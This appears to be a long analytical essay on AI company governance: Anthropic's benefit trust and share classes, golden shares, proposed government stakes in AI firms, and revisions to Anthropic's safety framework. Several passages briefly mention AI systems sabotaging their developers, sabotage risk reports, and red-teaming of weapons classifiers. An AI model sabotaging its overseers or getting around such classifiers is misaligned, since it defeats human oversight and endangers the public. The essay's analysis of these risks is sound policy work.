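Anthropic picked the first five trustees. Since then, the trustees have appointed their successors by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. They receive no stake in the company. Because terms are short, an outspoken trustee who annoys the others can lose the seat within a year.

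Zinner adds that the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption. Management can't reject a candidate, but it learns the name early enough to argue against the appointment.

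Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Lichtenberg lists three other current trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

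Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its choice of directors supports this view.

| Director | Background | Appointed | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
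| Chris Liddell | Former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft | February 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | On the safety and risk committee |

These directors have run large organizations, and Narasimhan comes from an industry where regulators can block a product from sale. None specializes in AI safety. This may matter less because directors can hire specialists, but a director who can't judge a technical argument will tend to rely on the managers who present it.

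The trust was also slow to fill seats, adding one director in 2024 and one in 2025, although its schedule had reportedly entitled it to a majority of the then five-member board by late 2024. It first held a majority in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, and lost it about five weeks later when Kreps resigned. loops found the seat still empty on October 7. During those months the trust's directors held three of the six filled seats, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

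Anthropic also rewrote its charter for the stock market during this period. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat. Their failure to do so suggests that they trusted management or did not think they might suddenly need the majority. Neither would be improper, but trustees who expected a serious conflict with the founders would probably have moved faster.

### What the trust has demonstrably done

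Choosing directors is the only formal power the trustees have visibly used. They have also reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of a model, which is some evidence that they take part in decisions about specific models. But a company may accept advice because it agrees with it, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the trustees wanted a limit the managers opposed.

The trust also had a part in Anthropic's decision to weaken its safety framework in February 2026. The framework lets the board approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise on the change but not veto it. Directors they had chosen held three of the six occupied board seats at the time, enough to force a tie if all three had voted against the change. The change went ahead, and no trustee objected publicly.

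Perhaps the trustees thought the new rules were better, but this is still the clearest known case in which Anthropic loosened a commitment while the trust had some power to resist, and the trust did not stop it. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger record of resisting, since it formally requested a delay twice.

Anthropic expects the trust to matter mainly in extreme events, so the trust's record so far is only weak evidence of whether it works. Outsiders can learn more from the rules about who can overrule the trust.

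### The original failsafe

From the start, Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The Harvard account lists this failsafe, which requires a supermajority of stockholders, and two other ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors.

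The company's charter set the supermajority at 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. This excluded the trust's own Class T stock and nonvoting preferred stock, so a large investor without votes could not take part. Until November 2025 there was also an alternative route, requiring majorities among the founders and the preferred stockholders.

Raising the bar for an override from 75% to 85% of the votes reduced the share needed to block one from just over 25% to just over 15%. A group of founders with 16% could then have protected the trustees on their own. The drafters chose a rising bar because they thought the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

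By September 2026 the charter no longer contained a stockholder override. loops found only a rule for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. So shortly before the largest change in the company's ownership, outsiders could not look up who could remove the trustees.

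### Who can override the trust after the offering

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. It announced the closing of the offering on November 20, after investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The new share structure took effect at the closing.

Its main addition is the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement. The founders use the share to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing new stock can't dilute it, and a founder can give away nearly all of their shares and still have a say in how it is voted.

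The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, which they hold through a jointly owned company. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A votes, so the holders of ordinary shares decide the question. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in that company has stayed below three for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could control a majority of the general vote.

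Anthropic issues its Class E shares, which carry limited votes, to employees other than the founders. These shares matter because of the failsafe. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

The new rules therefore replace a supermajority of investors with a coalition of insiders. The table shows who should prevail in a formal dispute.

| Dispute | Who prevails |
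|---|---|
| Outside shareholders against the founders | The founders, on general matters |
| Outside shareholders against the trust | The trust, unless the founders and employees turn against it |
| Founders against the trust, with employees supporting the trust | The trust |
| Founders and employees against the trust | The founders and employees |

This protects the company very well from the stock market. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but neither can vote on general matters.

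Even without a vote, a supplier that owns stock can influence Anthropic if it can delay a payment or a shipment. Five of the seven companies that bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the offering already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and some suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used such rights to influence the company.

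The arrangement is much weaker against the founders, who run the company and decide much of what the trustees hear about. They need only the employees' support to override the trust. Outsiders who might object, including shareholders who invested because of the company's reputation for caution, have no say in that decision.

Once the Class F share lapses, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. The trust would then be the strongest single power in the company, because the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL reports that the filing also covers the possibility that the Class T stock passes to someone with no duty to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit, but those rules leave them very wide discretion, as at any public benefit corporation.

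### Ben & Jerry's and the board that its owner could not dismiss

Whether anyone should be able to remove the people who guard a company's mission is a question older than AI companies. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. Unilever could appoint only two of up to 11 directors. The independent members chose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

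For about two decades the arrangement caused little serious trouble, and the brand's sales grew to roughly $1 billion a year. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several US states, including Arizona and New Jersey, sold pension holdings in Unilever in response. Unilever could not dismiss the board, but it owned the Israeli business, and in June 2022 it sold that business to the local licensee, who kept selling in the territories.

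The board sued but failed to obtain an injunction, and the two sides settled that December. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new company introduced term limits and declared that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer eligible to serve.

### The argument for guardians whom someone can remove

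The legal scholars Fried and Reiter compared this board with the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic in a 2026 paper, which Fortune (2026) described in June. They argue that guardians whom nobody can remove harm investors and eventually the mission they are supposed to protect.

Their case starts from the fact that guardians control a company without owning any of it. Guardians lose nothing when a decision costs investors billions, so they have no financial reason to ask whether a small gain for the mission justifies a large loss.

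Unless investors can remove the guardians, nothing inside the company makes the guardians consider investors' losses. Ben & Jerry's directors, for example, could take a political stand at the expense of Unilever's shareholders, who had no vote that could stop them.

The harm to the mission comes from how investors respond. Those who expect unlimited costs will pay less for shares or stay away, and a company without capital can't do much for its mission. Existing investors will look for a way around the guardians, as Unilever did. OpenAI's investors also turned against its nonprofit's control after the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general to change its 2025 agreement.

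A failsafe that lets a supermajority remove the guardians is meant to prevent this fight by giving them a reason to take investors' losses seriously. The guardians still have a lot of freedom in ordinary disputes, because a supermajority is hard to assemble, but they will avoid a decision so costly that nearly everyone would unite against it. For this reason Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's trust a better model than OpenAI's Foundation, though they do not think it resolves the tension between profit and mission.

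The Ben & Jerry's case is weak evidence that irremovable guardians seriously harm investors. The brand prospered for two decades under its independent board, and the pension holdings that the states sold were a tiny part of a company worth more than €100 billion. The case is better evidence that such guardians can fail at their own mission, since the ice cream stayed on sale in the territories.

But the board failed because Unilever controlled the business and could sell it. A failsafe would not have changed that. If anything, the board's weakness shows that guardians need power over operations as well as secure posts. Anthropic's trustees can influence operations only through the directors they choose.

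The comparison also leaves out a difference in the harm that overly timid guardians could allow. At an ice cream company, a cause loses a supporter, but at an AI company, people outside the company could be badly hurt, and their losses don't appear in the share price. A failsafe that makes guardians give more weight to investors' losses doesn't make them give more weight to the public's. It therefore moves their decisions toward investors' preferences in every case, even when the guardians were already too cautious about confronting the company.

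### Whether a failsafe defeats the purpose

Critics can reply that the people who hold a failsafe are the same people the trustees are meant to restrain. Like any promise with a fixed penalty for backing out, the trust would then fail once those people had enough to gain from overriding it.

A formal override may never take place, because trustees who expect to lose will give way beforehand. Outsiders will then see no serious disagreement between the trust and the company. Fried and Reiter would call this moderation, and sometimes they would be right, but it is hard to tell from outside whether trustees are moderate or intimidated.

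A failsafe can also weaken the trust as a signal of what kind of firm adopted it. In the earlier example, a group of trustees with a veto cost a committed firm 4 and an uncommitted firm 15, while being trusted was worth 10. Suppose 5 of the uncommitted firm's 15 comes from ordinary delays and 10 from the chance that the trustees will one day block something enormous. If a failsafe reduced the second part to 2, the trust would cost the uncommitted firm only 7, less than the 10 it would gain from being trusted. It would then adopt the trust too, and outsiders could no longer tell the two firms apart.

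Fried and Reiter have a good answer to this. Without a failsafe, investors might demand such favorable terms that the trust would cost even the committed firm 12, and neither firm would adopt it. In this example, the failsafe preserves the signal only if it leaves the uncommitted firm's second cost above 5. So it matters how expensive an override is, and for which firm.

The old failsafe did fairly well on this test. An override at 85% would have required almost everyone with a vote to agree, including people with different interests and views of the company. The founders or a few large holders could have blocked it even if other investors supported it.

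The new failsafe needs fewer kinds of people to use it, and it no longer fits Fried and Reiter's argument well. They valued a failsafe because it made guardians consider investors' losses. Outside investors can't use this one, so it makes the trustees consider what the founders and employees want. Those groups also own a lot of stock. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the rest would still be worth about $4 billion.

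The Class E vote gives Anthropic's employees a formal role in a conflict over the trustees, so they could be a check on the founders. Many joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and some would probably vote against removing the trustees over a safety dispute. But there is no strong reason to expect employees to side with the trustees against a popular chief executive and their own financial interests. In the one comparable episode, a staff revolt at OpenAI reversed Altman's dismissal.

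There is still a case for allowing someone to overrule the trustees. They appoint their own successors, so a few bad choices could leave the company with trustees who are careless, captured by a supplier or wrong, and without an override nobody else could correct this. The founders may be the most likely to notice. If nobody could ever change the trust, its original terms would also have to suit a technology that has changed greatly since 2023.

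A trust that has gone wrong will usually still be wrong a year later, while a release that the trustees have blocked loses much of its commercial value in that time. If the failsafe for overriding the trust took effect only a year after the vote, and the company had to publish its reasons at the start, the founders and employees could still replace bad trustees but would gain much less by removing good ones to release a blocked model.

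## Golden shares and government vetoes

Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trustees, so the trust restrains the company only while insiders allow it. A golden share instead gives an outsider, usually a government, a veto over certain decisions, however the other shareholders vote. The share has little or no economic value.

Two American deals from 2025 show that a government's veto power over a company depends little on how much of the company it owns. In June the federal government took a single share in U.S. Steel, which pays nothing but gives the government the right to stop the company from closing a factory. In August it took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything.

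An ordinary stake gives its holder power only if it is large, and a board seat is one vote among several. Founders' super-voting shares, such as Anthropic's Class F, leave power with insiders. The Class T share held by Anthropic's trustees elects directors but doesn't block decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's special stock is closer to a golden share because it carries a veto over some changes, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

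### What an outside veto adds

A firm can drop a benefit charter with only its own shareholders' votes, which xAI obtained easily. Removing a golden share also requires the holder's consent, so insiders cannot back out on their own.

This can make the share a stronger signal than a trust with a failsafe. In the earlier example, a failsafe cut an uncommitted firm's cost from 15 to 7, which made imitation worthwhile. With a golden share, the cost stays at 15 as long as the holder would use the veto.

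The firm also has to volunteer, whereas U.S. Steel and its Japanese buyer accepted the government's share because they needed approval for their merger.

And the holder can always let the firm off, as happened more than once in Britain.

### Britain's special shares

When Margaret Thatcher's government sold state-owned companies in the 1980s, it kept a special share in many of them, usually with a face value of £1. Most of these shares guarded against takeovers, often by preventing any one investor from holding more than 15% of the votes.

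In 1988 the British government had a special share in the oil company Britoil, but it let BP take the company over after BP gave assurances about its plans for the business. In 1989 ministers gave up the special share in Jaguar more than a year before it was due to expire, and Ford bought the carmaker. Neither Britoil nor Jaguar could have removed the veto alone, but in both cases the government preferred the deal.

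The European Court of Justice then struck down some of the shares that governments wanted to keep. It reasoned that special shares discourage investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's share in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport, rejecting Britain's argument that the share's limits were ordinary company rules that any investor accepted when buying in. Britain gave up the share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

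A year before the BAA ruling, the court had upheld Belgium's special shares in two energy companies and struck down France's special share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. The Belgian minister could object only to certain decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, and had to act within a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. The French rules set no precise criteria for refusing consent. So the court accepted a narrow veto with stated grounds, which is also the kind outsiders can most easily check.

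### The U.S. Steel share

The American government had never held a golden share before 2025, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. President Biden had blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it in June 2025 on several conditions, including a golden share for the government.

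Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* notes that the security agreement itself is not public. The main terms are known from the company's own summary and from a list that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted, which Fortune (2025) reported. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel cannot:

- close or idle its existing plants, with some exceptions
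- move production or jobs abroad
- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh
- change its name
- reincorporate overseas
- buy certain competing businesses
- reduce the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest

The share has no expiry date, and its holder also appoints one director. S&P Global reports that the company needs written consent from Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump gave the consent powers to an under secretary of commerce and named a Commerce Department lawyer as the director.

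The government used the share within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them (Fortune, 2025). Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use his veto, and the company dropped the plan. According to a White House statement quoted by Transport Topics, the threat was enough. This is good evidence that a golden share can change an operating decision that managers have already made. Britain's takeover rules were rarely meant to do that. Outsiders may not hear about every use of the power, because a threat leaves no formal record.

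Courts can do little about how the government uses the law behind the share. The *Harvard Law Review* comment explains that judges cannot review a president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security, and it concludes that a challenge to the share's terms would probably fail. The comment welcomes the share's flexibility. Most security agreements set fixed limits, while a golden share lets a company argue each case and perhaps persuade the government not to object. This is convenient for the company and the government, but it is a weakness for anyone relying on the veto, since nobody can predict what the holder will allow.

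### The proposals for AI firms

In 2026 politicians and AI executives discussed several ways for the government to own part of the industry. Most would share money without giving the government control over the firms' decisions.

| Arrangement | Government's share of the profits | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel's golden share (in force since 2025) | None | Veto over listed decisions, one director |
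| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% | None reported |
| Trump administration's talks | Undecided | None reported |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half the votes, and directors |

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and hoped other AI firms would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI presents the idea as a way to give the public a share of AI's gains.

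The offer is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is a committed firm, because giving away 5% costs a committed firm and an uncommitted one the same, as with the $1 billion gift to a university. The uncommitted firm may even gain more from it, if a grateful government is slower to object to its releases. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favor.

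Trump said in June that the public could become partners in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, took this as an endorsement of government stakes. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred to put them in a sovereign wealth fund. Both ideas concern who gets the money. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found that the White House had published no details as of July.

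Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further. It would make companies with more than $200 million a year in AI-related sales issue enough new shares to a public fund to give it half of their stock. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's finances without risking a lawsuit.

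With half the votes, the commission could veto any shareholder proposal that needs a majority. Shareholders don't vote on model releases, so it would have to influence those through its directors. The fund's power would come from the ordinary votes that go with owning half the company, not from a golden share with a list of decisions that need its consent.

The bill could also disrupt existing structures. It requires half of every class of stock and overrides any conflicting charter provision. Read literally, it would give the commission half of the class that lets Anthropic's trustees elect most of the board, and the commission and trustees could then deadlock. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

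Anthropic has not refused a government stake on the record, although headlines have suggested it did. Freifeld and Alper of Reuters cited one unnamed source who said the company and the administration had not discussed the idea, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company has proposed sovereign wealth funds that would hold stakes in AI.

No American AI developer is known to have issued a golden share. The nearest case is ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. The press calls this a golden share, though on paper it is closer to a small stake with a board seat.

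### When the holder wants faster release

A veto over releasing dangerous models only works if its holder wants to stop those releases. If an AI firm gave the US government such a veto, and the government was worried mainly about losing to China, it would consent whenever the firm asked.

The share would then also fail as a signal. If an uncommitted firm expects to lose 15 under cautious trustees, and expects the government to block only a fifth as much as they would, it expects to lose about 3 under the share. Being trusted is worth 10, so it adopts the share too. To separate committed firms from uncommitted ones, the government would have to block at least two thirds as much as the trustees would.

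A badly chosen list of veto powers could do harm. Under its golden share arrangement, U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to idle a plant. If an AI firm needed government consent to withdraw a model or shut down a data center, a government that wanted to move quickly could stop it from pausing. The list should therefore cover only decisions that reduce safety, such as releasing a model despite a failed test.

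Washington's preferences are hard to predict. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calls Trump's AI policy laissez-faire, yet in June 2026 his administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and it has held back OpenAI's most powerful ones. It did both without owning a share in either company. A golden share would add something only if its terms specified in advance when the government must object, and the terms of the U.S. Steel share don't.

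Owning stock would give the government another reason to favor growth. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a delay that cut its value by 1% would cost a 5% owner $500 million, less than an hour of federal spending. The same 1% fall across the $7 trillion fund that Senator Bernie Sanders's office expects from his bill would cost $70 billion, and the fund would be paying every American. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points to Norway, where the state's financial dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. A government with a veto is more trustworthy if it owns no stock that a delay could hurt, which is a good reason to keep a golden share free of financial value.

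A second veto holder would help more. If a release needed consent from both the federal government and a body outside the AI race, such as a state attorney general or a panel with fixed terms, the stricter of the two would decide. But either could also block a release for bad reasons.

### Politics, speed and favors

That risk is the main objection to government vetoes in general. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that governments with such powers consistently put politics above commercial judgment. It cites France, which spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault and defeat a voting rule that the board wanted. It also cites Airbus, where French and German leaders bargained over which country's workers would lose their jobs when the company had to restructure.

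These cases involve ordinary stakes, which R Street calls golden shares, so they are weaker evidence about a veto limited to a short list. But R Street raises a serious concern that a government able to delay a model might use that power to influence what the model says about politics. A short list formally forbids this, but Granite City shows that a government can get what it wants through a private threat, and a firm waiting for consent to a release worth billions might make large concessions.

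Tech Policy Press's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests keeping public stakes in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and capping or suspending their votes. This suits a stake meant to share money, but not a golden share, which does nothing without its veto. Those who want the veto need open procedures instead, which the Sanders bill provides better than the U.S. Steel share does. The bill's commissioners would serve five-year terms, own no AI stock and publish their votes every quarter. The president could remove them only for cause, though the Supreme Court has weakened that kind of protection in recent years. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, similarly argues that stakes created by Congress would be more accountable and transparent.

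The U.S. government's recent investments in companies are much less open than the 2008 bank rescues were. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) notes that they lack the special inspector general and congressional panel that oversaw the rescues.

Critics also expect state involvement to slow firms down. R Street partly blames Germany's late start in broadband on the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom, arguing that the stake led the company to protect its old copper network. It concedes that Airbus, also partly state-owned, became a serious rival to Boeing. A safety veto is meant to slow some releases, but it might slow safe ones too. A short list of decisions open to veto and a deadline for objecting, as in the Belgian case, would limit this risk.

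The objection about favors is harder to answer. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that companies buying AI might choose the supplier with the best relationship with the White House over the one with the best product, and that a government with directors at every large AI firm could coordinate the whole industry. The Sanders bill forbids such coordination, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors have the same goals. A golden share that gave the government no directors or profits would avoid much of this problem, especially if every large developer issued one on the same terms. If the law required them to, though, issuing the share would no longer signal a company's own commitment.

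## Published safety frameworks

A firm writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it without anyone else's consent, whereas a golden share needs an outsider willing to hold it. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other firms had followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some laws now require such documents but leave most of the content to the firms.

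### One threshold and its safeguard

A framework consists mostly of if-then commitments. If a model can do some dangerous thing, the firm will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. They also include limits on who is exempt from the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

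Keeping a promise like this is better evidence about a firm than making it early, as with OpenAI's old cap on returns. Anthropic kept this one by activating ASL-3 in May 2025, although it couldn't tell for certain whether its models had crossed the threshold. It described the cost as reasonable, so this shows that Anthropic would bear a moderate cost but not whether it would bear a very large one.

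### The pause clause and its exceptions

In the 2023 version, Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to prevent it.

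Version 2.0, from October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote now let it lower those safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle, though few readers would have gathered this from the main text.

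Anthropic also published a list of its failures to meet the first version of its framework. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do, so they might have understated the danger. The new version extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That reasoning is fair, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, but it still responded to a missed deadline by allowing more time.

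Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Anthropic said that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, and that few employees could carry out a theft. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it began to apply. None of these changes was big enough to cause a scandal, and Schelling expected promises to erode through small steps like these.

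### What version 3.0 removed and added

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document. The table compares the two versions on the main points.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic won't train or release them, unless a rival moves first | No general promise to stop |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
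| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Requires a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold |
| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Requires security against theft by states | Company safety goals, plus recommendations to the industry |
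| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Published safety goals | None required | Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Published assessment of overall risk | None required | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic dropped its threshold for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher when its models were close to crossing it. On February 10, two weeks before the change, it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report that day on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it was already doing part of what the threshold would have required.

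The Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments and that it will grade its own progress openly. It has met some of them. By April it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The goal, due by January 1, 2027, was to match everything that outside participants in its bounty program could find. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence of success, so the goal wasn't a formality, but the company chose the goal, the comparison and the standard for success.

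A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. Anthropic must explain how dangerous it thinks they are and why it believes the benefits justify the danger. It must admit when the risk is high in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small next to that of its rivals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, which is one of the few cases in which the company can't proceed without the trustees.

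Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the published version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust decide whether too much has been left out. The reviewers see nearly everything, cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

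### What would delay a model now

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, and both involve highly capable models.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

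Neither promise applies when several firms are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation most people worry about. A single close competitor of any kind releases Anthropic from the first promise, and a single reckless competitor releases it from the second. Anthropic also has to stop only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about other firms' unreleased models and private safeguards, so it can go ahead when it doesn't know.

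Anthropic's third promise is to make a serious effort to copy any rival's safeguard that works significantly better at a similar cost, but this doesn't require a delay. Williams and Freund point out that the policy leaves open whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

Four revisions followed between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, a freedom every company already has. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by letting the trustees request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose where it has removed material from a public report, but it also narrowed internal access to the full version from all regular staff to at least 200 people.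 Employees who read the unredacted report are best placed to notice if the public one is misleading. Version 3.4 was still current at the start of December.

### The argument about rivals

Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its general promise to stop, mainly that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one firm paused while others carried on, the least careful firms would set the pace, and the firm that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

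Suppose two rival firms each have a powerful new model without adequate safeguards, and each can release it or wait. A committed firm subtracts the danger to the public from its profit, while an uncommitted firm counts only the profit.

| The firm | Its rival | Firm's profit | Danger to the public | Payoff if committed | Payoff if uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
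| Releases | Waits | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Waits | Releases | 1 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Releases | Releases | 5 | 8 | −3 | 5 |

If the rival waits, the committed firm prefers to wait too, for a payoff of 5 instead of 2. If the rival releases, the committed firm prefers to release, for a payoff of −3 instead of −5. Waiting alone would reduce the danger only from 8 to 6 and would cost the firm 4 in profit, which also stands for influence and the means to do research. The uncommitted firm releases in both cases. So when the rival is careless, both types release, and outsiders can't tell from a firm's behavior which type it is.

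The result depends on how much danger the second release adds. If it raised the danger from 6 to 11 instead of 8, the committed firm would get −6 by releasing and −5 by waiting, so it would wait even on its own. The amount added depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so a second one may add little. A second model may also add little to the risk of theft by a state, which can pick the firm with the worst security. But if the danger is that an AI system sabotages the company that built it, each firm that trains such a system adds its own chance of disaster, and a firm that pauses removes its share.

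Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for weapons and theft than for AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. Yet Anthropic kept its unconditional promise on weapons, where acting alone does the least good by this reasoning, and promises only to monitor and report on the risk of sabotage. The most likely explanation is cost, since the ASL-3 protections were already running and affordable.

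Anthropic's second reason is that its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies ended. This ambiguity is a good reason to doubt that crossing a threshold would persuade anyone else to act, but a weak reason for dropping the promise to stop, because Anthropic had dealt with the uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway.

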